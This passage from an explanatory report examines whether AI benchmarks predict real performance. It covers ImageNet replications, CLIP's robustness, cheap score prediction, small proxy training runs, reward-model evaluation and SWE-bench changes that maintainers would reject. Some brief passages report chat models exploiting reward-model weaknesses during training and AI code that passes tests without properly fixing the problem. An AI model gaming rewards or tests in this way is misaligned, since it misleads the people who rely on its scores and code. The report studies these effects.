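Each point of accuracy gained on the old images therefore corresponded to 1.11 points on the new ones, or 1.69 points for CIFAR-10. Later models' lead over earlier ones grew on the new images, whereas much of it should have disappeared if developers had merely fitted their models to the old images. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

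ImageNet scores were a good guide to models' ranking and direction of improvement, but a poor guide to their accuracy on new data. The ranking was easy to preserve because the models' original accuracies varied widely, from 21% to 83%. At the top, PNASNet and NASNet changed places, but the original gap between them was smaller than the margin of error.

That experiment changed the test images but kept the trained models. In 2024 Salaudeen and Hardt changed the training data as well. They built ImageNot, a dataset similar in size to ImageNet but very different in content, and trained models on it from scratch. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites their results for six learning algorithms, which ranked in the same order as on ImageNet and improved on one another by similar amounts. Two unrelated rankings of six would match exactly about once in 720 tries. This is good evidence that the algorithms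 that did best on ImageNet were better algorithms and not just suited to its photographs. But all six learned from images sorted into classes, so they don't count as new systems for the purposes of this report.

The relation also began to weaken as models improved. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' accuracy on ImageNet's original labels with their accuracy on a corrected set. The two rose together in a nearly straight line among the weaker half of the models, but less consistently among the stronger half. Several models agreed with the corrected labels more often than the original labels did. Once a model is more accurate than the original labels, a higher score on them may only mean that it reproduces more of their mistakes.

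### CLIP leaves the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues showed that the straight-line pattern was common. They compared accuracy on familiar data, from the same source as the training data, with accuracy on shifted data, such as wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. For most of the shifts they studied, the results fitted

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shifted}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{familiar}})+b$$

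where *A* is accuracy and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the pair of datasets. Models with different architectures, amounts of training data and training times fell on the same line, so anyone who knew a model's familiar accuracy could predict its shifted accuracy. The pattern was weaker for some shifts, including one between tissue slides from different hospitals.

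CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, did not fall on the line. Earlier classifiers learned from images that people had sorted into classes, whereas OpenAI trained CLIP to match 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short written description of each class, so it needs no labelled examples from ImageNet.

OpenAI reported that CLIP scored 76.2% on the original ImageNet test, the same as ResNet-101, a standard model trained on ImageNet. On the new photographs collected by Recht and colleagues, ResNet-101 scored 64.3%, almost exactly the 64.4% that their fitted line predicts. CLIP scored 70.1%, which the line predicts for a model with an original score of about 81%. CLIP ranked below ResNet-152 on the original test, where ResNet-152 had scored 78.3%, but scored three points above it on the new photographs. CLIP's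 lead over ResNet-101 was much larger on sketches of the same classes, where CLIP scored 60% and ResNet-101 scored 25%.

CLIP's training improved its performance on unfamiliar images in a way that its ImageNet score did not reflect. In the causal model used for drugs, this is a favourable bypassing effect. The score and performance on unfamiliar images also moved in opposite directions when OpenAI fitted a classifier to CLIP's internal features using ImageNet's labelled images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly.

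CLIP's training method and training data were both new, and either could have caused the departure. Learning from text might produce a more general representation of a dog than learning from class numbers does. Or the training images, which came from across the internet, might have included many sketches, odd angles and unusual settings, so the shifted tests would have been closer to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet.

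In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Fang and colleagues tested whether CLIP's robustness came from its training images or from learning from language. They recovered the original captions of some ImageNet photographs and trained models on the captioned photographs with CLIP's method. Those models were hardly more robust than ordinary ImageNet models. The researchers concluded that the diversity of CLIP's training images was the main cause of its robustness, and that learning from language contributed little or nothing.

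If they are right, a conventional model trained on sufficiently varied images should also leave the line, while a model trained by CLIP's method on ImageNet should stay on it. Watching only for new training methods would therefore be a mistake. In practice, the new method and the more varied data came together, because learning from captions let OpenAI use hundreds of millions of images that nobody had sorted into classes.

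Even for a familiar kind of model, a single ImageNet ranking can't be right for every use. *LOVM* (2023) describes a test in which researchers ranked vision models by ImageNet accuracy and applied that ranking to many datasets. The ranking failed to capture how the order of the models changed between datasets.

### Estimating a score from 50 questions

Running a large benchmark can take so much computing time that developers look for a proxy. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, cite a suite of language tests that took 4,200 GPU hours for one model. Benchmark-prediction methods test a new model on only a few dozen of the questions and estimate its score on the rest.

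The simplest method is to test the model on randomly chosen questions and report the share it gets right. With 50 questions, the standard error is about 6.5 points for a model whose true accuracy is 70%. More elaborate methods reduce this error by using older models' results on each question. A regression gives more weight to a question if the older models that answered it correctly also tended to do well overall. Other methods group questions that the same models tend to get right, and test the new model on one question from each group.

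Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods for estimating benchmark scores on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. In one experiment they fitted the methods on a random three-quarters of the models and tested them on the rest. In the other they fitted the methods on the weaker half of the models and tested them on the best 30%, which is closer to what happens when a developer evaluates a new leading model. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true scores, in percentage points.

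| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Random sample with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression had the smallest error for similar models, but for stronger ones its error was nearly three times that of the plain average. Asking more questions barely helped, and the error was still 11.1 points with 200 questions. Random sampling worked equally well in both experiments because it uses no information about older models.

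The regression probably fails because it learned from older models to adjust unusually high scores downwards. Suppose the older models average 50% and most of the variation between small samples is luck. A good regression will then pull extreme scores towards 50%, and might turn a sample score of 90% into an estimate of 75%. That adjustment is sensible for another model like the old ones, but if a new model really does answer 90% correctly, the estimate is 15 points too low.

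The corrected method avoids most of this problem. It uses the older models' results only to judge whether the sampled questions were easier or harder than the rest. If the new model has answered *n* of *N* questions, the estimate is

$$\hat s=\bar s_{\text{seen}}+\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\left(\bar p_{\text{unseen}}-\bar p_{\text{seen}}\right)$$

Here *s̄*seen is the share of the sampled questions the model answered correctly, and the *p̄* terms are its average predicted scores on the unseen and seen questions. Suppose a model answers 50 of 1,000 questions and gets 60% of them right. The predictions average 58% on those 50 and 64% on the other 950, which suggests the sample was harder than the rest. The estimate becomes 60 + 0.95 × 6 = 65.7%. If the older models' results are useless for predicting the new one, the predictions will tend to average about the same on both sets, and the estimate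 will stay close to 60%.

Even this method improved less on random sampling when the new model was unlike the older ones. It reduced error by 30% for similar models and by 13% for stronger ones. Zhang and colleagues also measured similarity directly, by how often two models got the same questions right or wrong beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Nearly all the methods that used older models tended to have larger errors on new models less similar to them.

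*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) provides evidence that rankings become less accurate, as well as scores. A method that underestimated every strong model by the same amount would still rank them correctly. But in a similar experiment, methods were fitted on weaker models and tested on the top 30%, and a random sample beat every method except the corrected one on all four measures of accuracy. Two of those measures were rank correlations.

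Zhang and colleagues recommend either the corrected method or a larger random sample. They overstate the sample's advantage when they claim that a random sample twice as large beats every other method even for similar models. In their results, 100 random questions gave an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.7 for the best regression with 50 questions. For a new leading model, though, the random sample is clearly safer than the regression.

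### Predicting a new model from its first few scores

Another way to save money is to run a few whole benchmarks and estimate a model's scores on the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks, which covered 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores.

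To predict a model's score on a benchmark, BenchPress starts from the average score over all models and benchmarks, adds an amount for how strong the model is and subtracts an amount for how hard the benchmark is. It then corrects this estimate using two underlying factors learned from the data. Ignoring a rescaling of the scores, suppose the average is 50, the model is 10 points better than average and the benchmark is 20 points harder than average. The first estimate is 40. If the benchmark tests coding and the model is unusually good at coding, the correction might raise it to 43. Two factors predicted hidden scores better than any other number of factors. The first tracked general ability, and the second separated kinds of task.

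Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each model, they fitted the method using only earlier releases, revealed a few of the model's scores at random, and predicted the others. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten.

Some of that improvement may come from how the researchers counted errors, because they treated each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Suppose a model has 30 published scores and they reveal ten. With the ten zeros included, the median falls between the fifth and sixth smallest of the 20 real errors, so 15 of the 20 actual predictions are worse than the reported figure. This barely affects the result with one known score, and with five known scores most of the entries are still real predictions. An error of about 5 points is therefore a more cautious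 summary than 2.57.

Errors of that size matter when models are close. In a separate test on hidden scores, which did not hold out new releases, BenchPress correctly ordered a median of 83.8% of model pairs across benchmarks, equivalent to a Kendall's tau of about 0.68. The median rose to 92.1% for pairs at least five points apart. If these medians are treated as overall rates, BenchPress ordered only about 56% of the closer pairs correctly, little better than chance. It can show that a model is far behind the leaders, but a buyer choosing between two leading models would still need to run the benchmark.

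BenchPress did much better on new models than the regressions that Zhang and colleagues tested on stronger models, but most of its 27 new models had close relatives among the earlier releases, whereas Zhang and colleagues removed every model of similar strength. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed a model's closest peers from the data, its scores became harder to predict. Their predictions for the newest third of models were also worse when based only on the oldest third than when based only on the middle third.

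The 27 models were therefore recent, but probably not very different in kind from earlier ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress can't reliably predict the scores of a model whose pattern of scores doesn't closely resemble any other model's. Properly testing that case would require a model like CLIP, which had an unusual combination of strengths.

### How much of the agreement comes from progress over time?

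Language benchmarks may agree partly because later models are better at nearly everything. In July 2026, the leaderboard that Zhu analysed had 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks ranked them similarly, with an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks, and a single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. Release date explained about half of the variation in the main underlying factor.

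Two benchmarks that test quite different abilities would still tend to rank a 2026 model above a 2024 one, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. That trend doesn't help someone choose between models released in the same month. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Most of the agreement remained, so models of the same age also differ in general ability.

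Zhu's two tests of economic benchmarks conflict on whether a general ranking is enough for choosing a new model. The structural test suggests that it is, while the predictive test suggests that it loses some accuracy. But the gain from using several factors was only about 4% of the variance of a typical score. The forecasts for each economic benchmark also used the other three, so the result does not show that academic tests alone could predict economic ones. Zhu did not run the stricter test of withholding all four economic benchmarks at once.

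### Public and hidden scores in a contest

A contest for AI agents produced a much worse result, with a rank correlation of −0.13 between public and hidden scores (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026, *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*). An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. The agents in this contest handled industrial equipment tasks, such as diagnosing faults. Of the 149 teams that registered, the correlation covers only the 13 with results in one of the contest's two tracks.

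All the teams used the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B, so the contest provides no evidence about rankings of different models. In the execution track, which produced the −0.13, teams changed how the agents carried out a fixed plan. In the planning track, they changed the instructions for making the plan.

Each team could see its score on 11 public tasks as it worked. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden tasks involving new kinds of equipment. The team with the highest public score for execution fell from 73% to 45% on the hidden tasks, while two others rose from 45% to 64%.

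Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores were unrelated to hidden performance, but there are too few data to show that. Each of the 11 tasks is worth about 9 points, so the leader's fall amounts to three tasks. The 13 teams had only five different public scores. The correlation of −0.13 has an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 0.5, so the public ranking could be moderately useful or misleading.

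The correlation was stronger in the planning track, at 0.69 across 20 teams, but average scores fell from 54% on the public tasks to 43% on the hidden ones. The hidden tasks may have been harder, or selection may have inflated the public scores, because each team had up to 50 attempts and the organisers kept its best public score. The public scores thus ranked teams fairly well but overstated their performance on new tasks, much as ImageNet scores did for image classifiers.

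The official ranking also depended on the scoring formula. One component should have counted for 10% of each track's score, but the organisers put it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Correcting the scale would have swapped first and second place. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of scale and track weights, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

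Even a perfect correlation in this contest would only have shown that rankings on one set of test tasks match rankings on another. The ImageNet studies compared models' results on different sets of photographs, and BenchPress predicts published scores, many of which developers reported for their own models. These comparisons take few resources and can expose a fragile test, since a ranking that changes with a new set of photographs or questions is unlikely to hold for real work. A ranking that stays the same may still not hold for real users, just as asphalt tests that matched the results of a laboratory wheel sometimes didn't match how the pavement performed.

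## Do small experiments show which new training method will win at full scale?

Small experiments predict fairly well which training data will produce the best larger model, but they are less reliable for judging new training algorithms. The advantage of new algorithms has tended to shrink once researchers tuned the competing algorithms properly and trained bigger models. Most of this evidence comes from models with up to about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), far fewer than the leading commercial systems have.

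Language model developers have to choose the training data, the architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside the network) and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters after each batch of text). Training a full-sized model for every option would cost too much, so developers compare the options in small training runs, called proxy runs, and use the winner in the large one. A proxy run uses the new method itself, which gives it an advantage over a test validated only on older systems. But developers still have to assume that the methods will rank in the same order in a larger model.

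Companies rarely find out whether the method that won their small experiments was also the best at full scale. A company that picks dataset A after a small experiment, and then trains a good large model on it, never learns whether dataset B would have produced a better one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) note the same gap in earlier studies, where researchers had either trained one impressive large model on the chosen data or checked their forecasts against a few large models.

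### How the winner can change with scale

Developers follow training mainly through the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next in a text. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to the results of several runs, that shows how loss falls as computation increases. Magnusson and colleagues use the form

$$L(C)=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}+E$$

Here *C* is the amount of computation and *E* is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. *A* is the loss's height above that floor when *C* is 1, and *α* determines how quickly that height shrinks as *C* grows.

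Suppose methods X and Y both have a floor of 2. X has *A* = 1 and *α* = 0.10, while Y has *A* = 1.2 and *α* = 0.15. The table gives computation in multiples of the smallest proxy run.

| Computation | Loss with X | Loss with Y | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.20 | X |
| 10 | 2.79 | 2.85 | X |
| 100 | 2.63 | 2.60 | Y |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | 2.43 | Y |

Y is worse than X in the smallest run but improves faster as computation increases, and it overtakes X at about 38 times the computation of that run. A developer who ranks the methods at either of the two smaller sizes will choose X and get the worse large model.

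The gap between the methods narrows from 0.20 to about 0.06 over the first two sizes, so a developer who fits a curve to each method could forecast the crossing. But small errors can make the forecast wrong. If Y's second run gave a loss of 2.90 instead of 2.85, its fitted curve would reach 2.51 at the largest size, and X would still appear slightly better. In practice, the developer would also have to estimate the floor, which this example treats as known.

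### Ranking datasets with small models

Magnusson and colleagues ran the comparison that developers usually skip. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 data recipes, such as web text with different filters or mixtures of two collections. With three random starting points for each combination, they trained 1,050 models, which took about 820,000 hours on H100 processors.

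The target was the average accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Ranking the recipes with 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of pairs in the right order, equivalent to a Kendall's tau of about 0.6. The researchers trained every model on 100 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the smaller models also used less text, and each needed only about 2% of the computation of a full-size run.

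That is a good result for a test that uses little compute, but about 60 of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 recipes were still in the wrong order. Some of those errors probably involved recipes that perform almost equally well. For some recipes, accuracy at the target size varied with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data.

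Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results from several small sizes. None led to better decisions than ranking at a single size with the same amount of computation. This is a little surprising, because a ranking at one size can't show whether trends will cross at larger sizes. They saw trends cross frequently, although they found it difficult to tell true crossings from noise. Errors in the fitted slopes may have caused as many wrong decisions as the curves prevented.

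Some benchmarks were much easier to forecast than others. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, ranked the recipes consistently with 100,000 times less computation than the target runs. Rankings based on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were little better than guessing until the models were close to full size. Benchmarks tended to be easier to forecast if the recipes' scores were far apart or varied little between runs.

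Many of the 25 recipes are variations on a few web collections, and the researchers warn that future recipes may behave differently. A recipe as unusual as the captioned images used to train CLIP would be a harder test of proxy runs than another filter on web text.

### Settings that favour one dataset

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every recipe at each model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this is the wrong comparison. A company will tune the large model's settings to suit the data it has chosen, so each recipe should be judged by how well it performs with its own ideal settings.

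The learning rate, which controls how far the optimiser moves the parameters at each step, mattered more than any other setting. Wang and colleagues compared DCLM, a filtered collection of web text, with a version from which they had removed more of the repeated text. In a model with 125 million parameters, DCLM gave better results than the other version at one common learning rate but worse results at a slightly higher one.

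A single training step shows how this can happen. The fall in loss is approximately

$$\eta g-\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2h$$

where *η* is the learning rate, *g* measures how well the data steers the model towards lower loss on the validation text, and *h* measures how much of that benefit a large step loses by overshooting. Suppose dataset P has *g* = 3 and *h* = 4, and dataset Q has *g* = 2 and *h* = 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the loss falls by 0.28 with P and by 0.195 with Q. At a learning rate of 1, it falls by 1 with P and by 1.5 with Q.

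Wang and colleagues then tested 23 data recipes, tuning each larger model separately for its recipe. This took more than 20,000 training runs. With standard learning rates, the small models' ranking of the recipes had a Spearman correlation below 0.75 with the tuned larger models' ranking. (Spearman correlation is another measure of agreement between rankings that runs from −1 to 1.) When they trained the small models with learning rates below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three families of small model they tried. They recommend a rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual.

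The one-step formula explains why rankings flip, but not why testing at a very low learning rate should identify the better dataset. In the example above, P does better at a low rate, but with each dataset at its own best learning rate, the loss would fall by 2 with Q and only 1.125 with P. The evidence for the repair is therefore the experiments and a mathematical proof for a much simpler kind of model.

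The experiments may also have favored the repair. According to Wang and colleagues, loss at a very low learning rate mainly reflects how similar the training text is to the validation text. Their main measure was loss on the Pile, a large text collection, and 10 of the 23 recipes were made from the Pile. Rankings on ordinary benchmarks improved too, so similarity to the Pile probably doesn't explain the whole result. But a new kind of data that helps for reasons other than similarity to the validation text could still do badly in such a test.

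### New architectures and optimisers

Researchers had similar problems earlier when comparing architectures. In 2021 Narang and colleagues re-tested many proposed changes to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in the same setting and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. In 2022 Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures at several sizes and found that the best one could change with scale.

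Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that both difficulties also affect optimisers. The inventors of many newer optimisers have claimed that theirs are 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Wen and colleagues define the speed-up as the amount of training text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the new optimiser needs. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens and the new one needs 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

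A new optimiser can look much faster than AdamW only because AdamW was poorly tuned. Several earlier teams had compared their optimisers with AdamW running on settings from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in those settings and made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

Wen and colleagues tuned 11 optimisers separately, including AdamW, on models with 130 to 520 million parameters. The largest speed-up over AdamW was 1.4 times, on the smallest model. They then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters using AdamW and some of the leading alternatives. Muon had been one of the best optimisers on the smaller models, but its speed-up fell to about 1.1 times. It also did not improve benchmark results, with an average accuracy across ten tasks of 67.0%, compared with 67.2% for AdamW.

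Curves fitted to 16 of these runs predict that Muon will be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. That would be a real case of the crossing in the earlier example, but nobody in the study trained a model that large to check. The developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, used a variant of Muon. Their success shows that the method can work at scale, but not that AdamW would have done worse.

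The best optimiser also depended on the amount of training text. Muon led when the models were trained on up to four times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but two others, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times. A concurrent study by Semenov and colleagues ranked two different optimisers above Muon. Wen and colleagues suspect this was largely because that study used smaller batches of text, which favour optimisers that average out noise.

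Stopping proxy runs early is another way to save money, but even if it works for choosing datasets, it may fail for choosing optimisers. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimisers could cross several times near the end of training, as the learning rate fell. Magnusson and colleagues found that partly trained models were as good for choosing datasets as fully trained models that had used the same amount of computation. The results probably differ because Magnusson and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every dataset, whereas different optimisers respond differently to the schedule.

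Small runs did predict the best training settings well. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to the best settings at 12 combinations of model size and amount of text, then used the curves to choose settings for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The resulting loss was within 0.003 of the loss from a full search at that size.

### Why task scores are harder to forecast than loss

Most users care about what a model can do, but a lower loss doesn't reliably mean a higher benchmark score. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how this problem arises when multiple-choice scores are calculated, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

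The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of questions. The scoring software then ignores everything except the listed answers and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. After that step, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. The software then marks the question right if the correct answer has the highest probability, which weakened the correlation further.

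Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from small models because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 30% and the three wrong ones 25%, 25% and 20%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 40% but one wrong answer 45%, so the score falls from 1 to 0 even though the correct answer has become more probable. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these shifts do not simply cancel out over many questions.

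One common approach is to forecast in two steps, first from computation to loss and then from loss to accuracy. For the second step, Magnusson and colleagues use an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{Acc}(L)=\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}+b$$

For a benchmark with four choices, *b* might be 0.25, the score from guessing, and *a* might be 0.75. If the midpoint *L*₀ is a loss of 2.5 and *k* is −10, an error of 0.05 in the forecast loss changes the forecast accuracy by about 9 percentage points near the midpoint. At a loss of 2.8, where the model still scores close to chance, the same error changes it by only about 2 points. A small error in forecast loss can therefore cause a large error in forecast accuracy when a model is starting to master the task.

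Magnusson and colleagues also found that choosing data takes less computation when the small models are scored by the probability they give to correct answers instead of by their accuracy. With 0.01% of the target computation, this method chose correctly in more than 80% of decisions on several benchmarks, including two coding ones. Small models solve too few coding problems for accuracy to separate the recipes, but the probability they give to a correct program still varies. Scoring by probability did not help on two maths benchmarks, and accuracy tended to become the better guide as the proxy models approached the target size.

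### Testing reward models by training with them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) provides the closest AI counterpart to a full-scale pavement trial. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The direct test of a reward model is to train a language model with it and have people judge its answers. Because this is slow and expensive, developers usually just test whether the reward model picks the better of two answers.

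Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran both kinds of test. They used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The chat model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train each copy towards its reward model's highest-scoring answer to each prompt and away from a lower-scoring one. They put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

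The table compares the resulting ratings with performance on one of the low-compute tests, which measures how often the reward model scores a correct answer higher than an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the cheap test | Rating of the trained chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 1200 |
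| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 61% | 1172 |

The chat model had a rating of 1178 before this training, so training with four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. The small-scale test put 22 of the 36 pairs in the right order and 10 in the wrong order, and the other four were ties. Many of the errors involve small differences in rating, and each rating has a margin of error of about 10 points. But InternLM2-20B did better than InternLM2-7B on the small-scale test and produced a chat model rated 31 points lower.

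The best predictor was a different small-scale test, which measures how often the reward model agrees with individual human votes on pairs of answers from other chat models. Frick and colleagues also tested whether each reward model could rank 20 chat models in the same order as people did, but this had almost no relation to the final ratings. They suggest that an overall ranking is too coarse, because training depends on judging one pair of answers at a time. Prediction improved further when they gave more weight to each reward model's worst categories, perhaps because a language model can exploit any weakness during training.

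Scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark for reward models, were negatively correlated with the final ratings. But the researchers had deliberately picked popular reward models that scored well on it, which narrowed the range of scores, as in the second asphalt trial. RewardBench could therefore still be good at separating strong reward models from weak ones.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their own tests and the final ratings. With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and that doesn't account for the many measures they compared. Their best test also closely resembled the final ratings, since both used votes from Chatbot Arena. The test may predict less well for people who use chat models differently from the site's visitors.

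The use of DPO also matters, because the chat model in this experiment wrote all its answers before training began. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common alternative, the model keeps writing new answers during training, so it has more chances to produce ones that the reward model scores too highly, an example of Goodhart's law. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO might need reward models with different strengths.

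Later studies also suggest caution about using benchmark scores to predict training results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models on a harder benchmark. Scores correlated strongly with performance when a reward model only had to pick the best of several answers, but were less decisive, though still helpful, for PPO training. A high-scoring reward model could still give much worse results if it was built from a different family of language models than the one being trained. The best reward model therefore depends partly on the model it will train, which a single leaderboard can't capture. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better chat model. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to produce longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their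 length much more stable.

Benchmarks failed to predict training results in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same chat model, and the reward rose steadily both times. On independent tests, the chat model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

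Lai and colleagues think the difference came from the reasons behind the reward models' correct choices. A reward model might prefer a sympathetic answer because it contains bullet points, and a chat model trained on that judgement may learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B, and the gap was similar or larger on the other two benchmarks. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged the reasons against its own explanations, so these figures partly measure agreement with Gemini. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same family as the chat model being trained, so the effect that Malik and colleagues found could explain some of the difference.

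*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a more general reason why accuracy is too crude a test. Accuracy counts all of a reward model's mistakes equally, but some affect training more than others. Misjudging an answer the chat model never writes does no harm during PPO, while overrating an answer the chat model can easily learn to give may ruin the training.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning from its early stages

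Developers also want to know which reinforcement learning method deserves a long and expensive run. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit an S-shaped curve to the share of problems that a model solves:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

The model's performance starts at *R*₀ and approaches a ceiling, *A*. It is halfway between the two after *C*mid of computation, and *B* controls how steeply it rises.

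This formula distinguishes a method that learns quickly from one that can improve further. Suppose two methods start at 20% and have *B* = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway there from its starting point after 1 unit of computation, while the second has a ceiling of 70% and needs 3 units to get halfway. After 1 unit, the first method leads 40% to 32.5%. After 10 units it is slightly behind, and after 100 it trails 59.6% to 68.5%. To choose correctly from a short run, a developer has to estimate each method's ceiling before either method is close to it.

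Khatri and colleagues claim that early results can help forecast which new training method will win at full scale. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, puts the study's computing at more than 400,000 hours on graphics processors. The researchers fitted their forecasts to results on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, so the fits are better evidence about similar problems than about new tasks.

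*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) is more cautious about long-range forecasts, because most training runs end well before the curve flattens. It compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which the score keeps rising with the logarithm of computation. Both fitted the early results almost perfectly (average *R*² above 0.99), although only the S-shaped curve has a ceiling. A good fit to a short run therefore can't show which method has the higher ceiling, or whether there is one. Forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the computation for maths and for average scores, but varied more for coding and planning. Doubling the computation is also small compared with the roughly 40-fold increase between the 150-million-parameter models and their targets in the study of training data.

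## Do AI capability benchmarks predict results in real work?

Benchmarks have overstated how much real work AI models can complete, and there is little evidence on whether they rank models correctly. Most field trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. These trials can show whether a high-scoring model brings a large benefit, but not whether a model with a higher score would bring a larger one. The most direct comparisons come from software, where researchers can check whether code that passes a benchmark is good enough to use.

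### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem is a real bug report or feature request that a programmer once resolved. A model gets the report or request and the code as it stood before the programmer's changes, and it solves the problem if its own changes pass a set of automated tests.

In a real project, a programmer submits changes as a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge them into the official code. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, recreated this step for *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one, or which model it was.

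Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its changes approved would get an adjusted score of 50%. This reduced the average gap between test scores and approval rates from 35 percentage points to 24, but maintainers would still have rejected roughly half the changes that passed the tests. The adjusted gap varied from 18 points in one project to 43 in another, so a correction measured in the first would have been too small for the second.

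The main cause is that the tests check only part of the job. Maintainers rejected some changes because the code was verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else. Some changes passed the tests without properly fixing the original problem.

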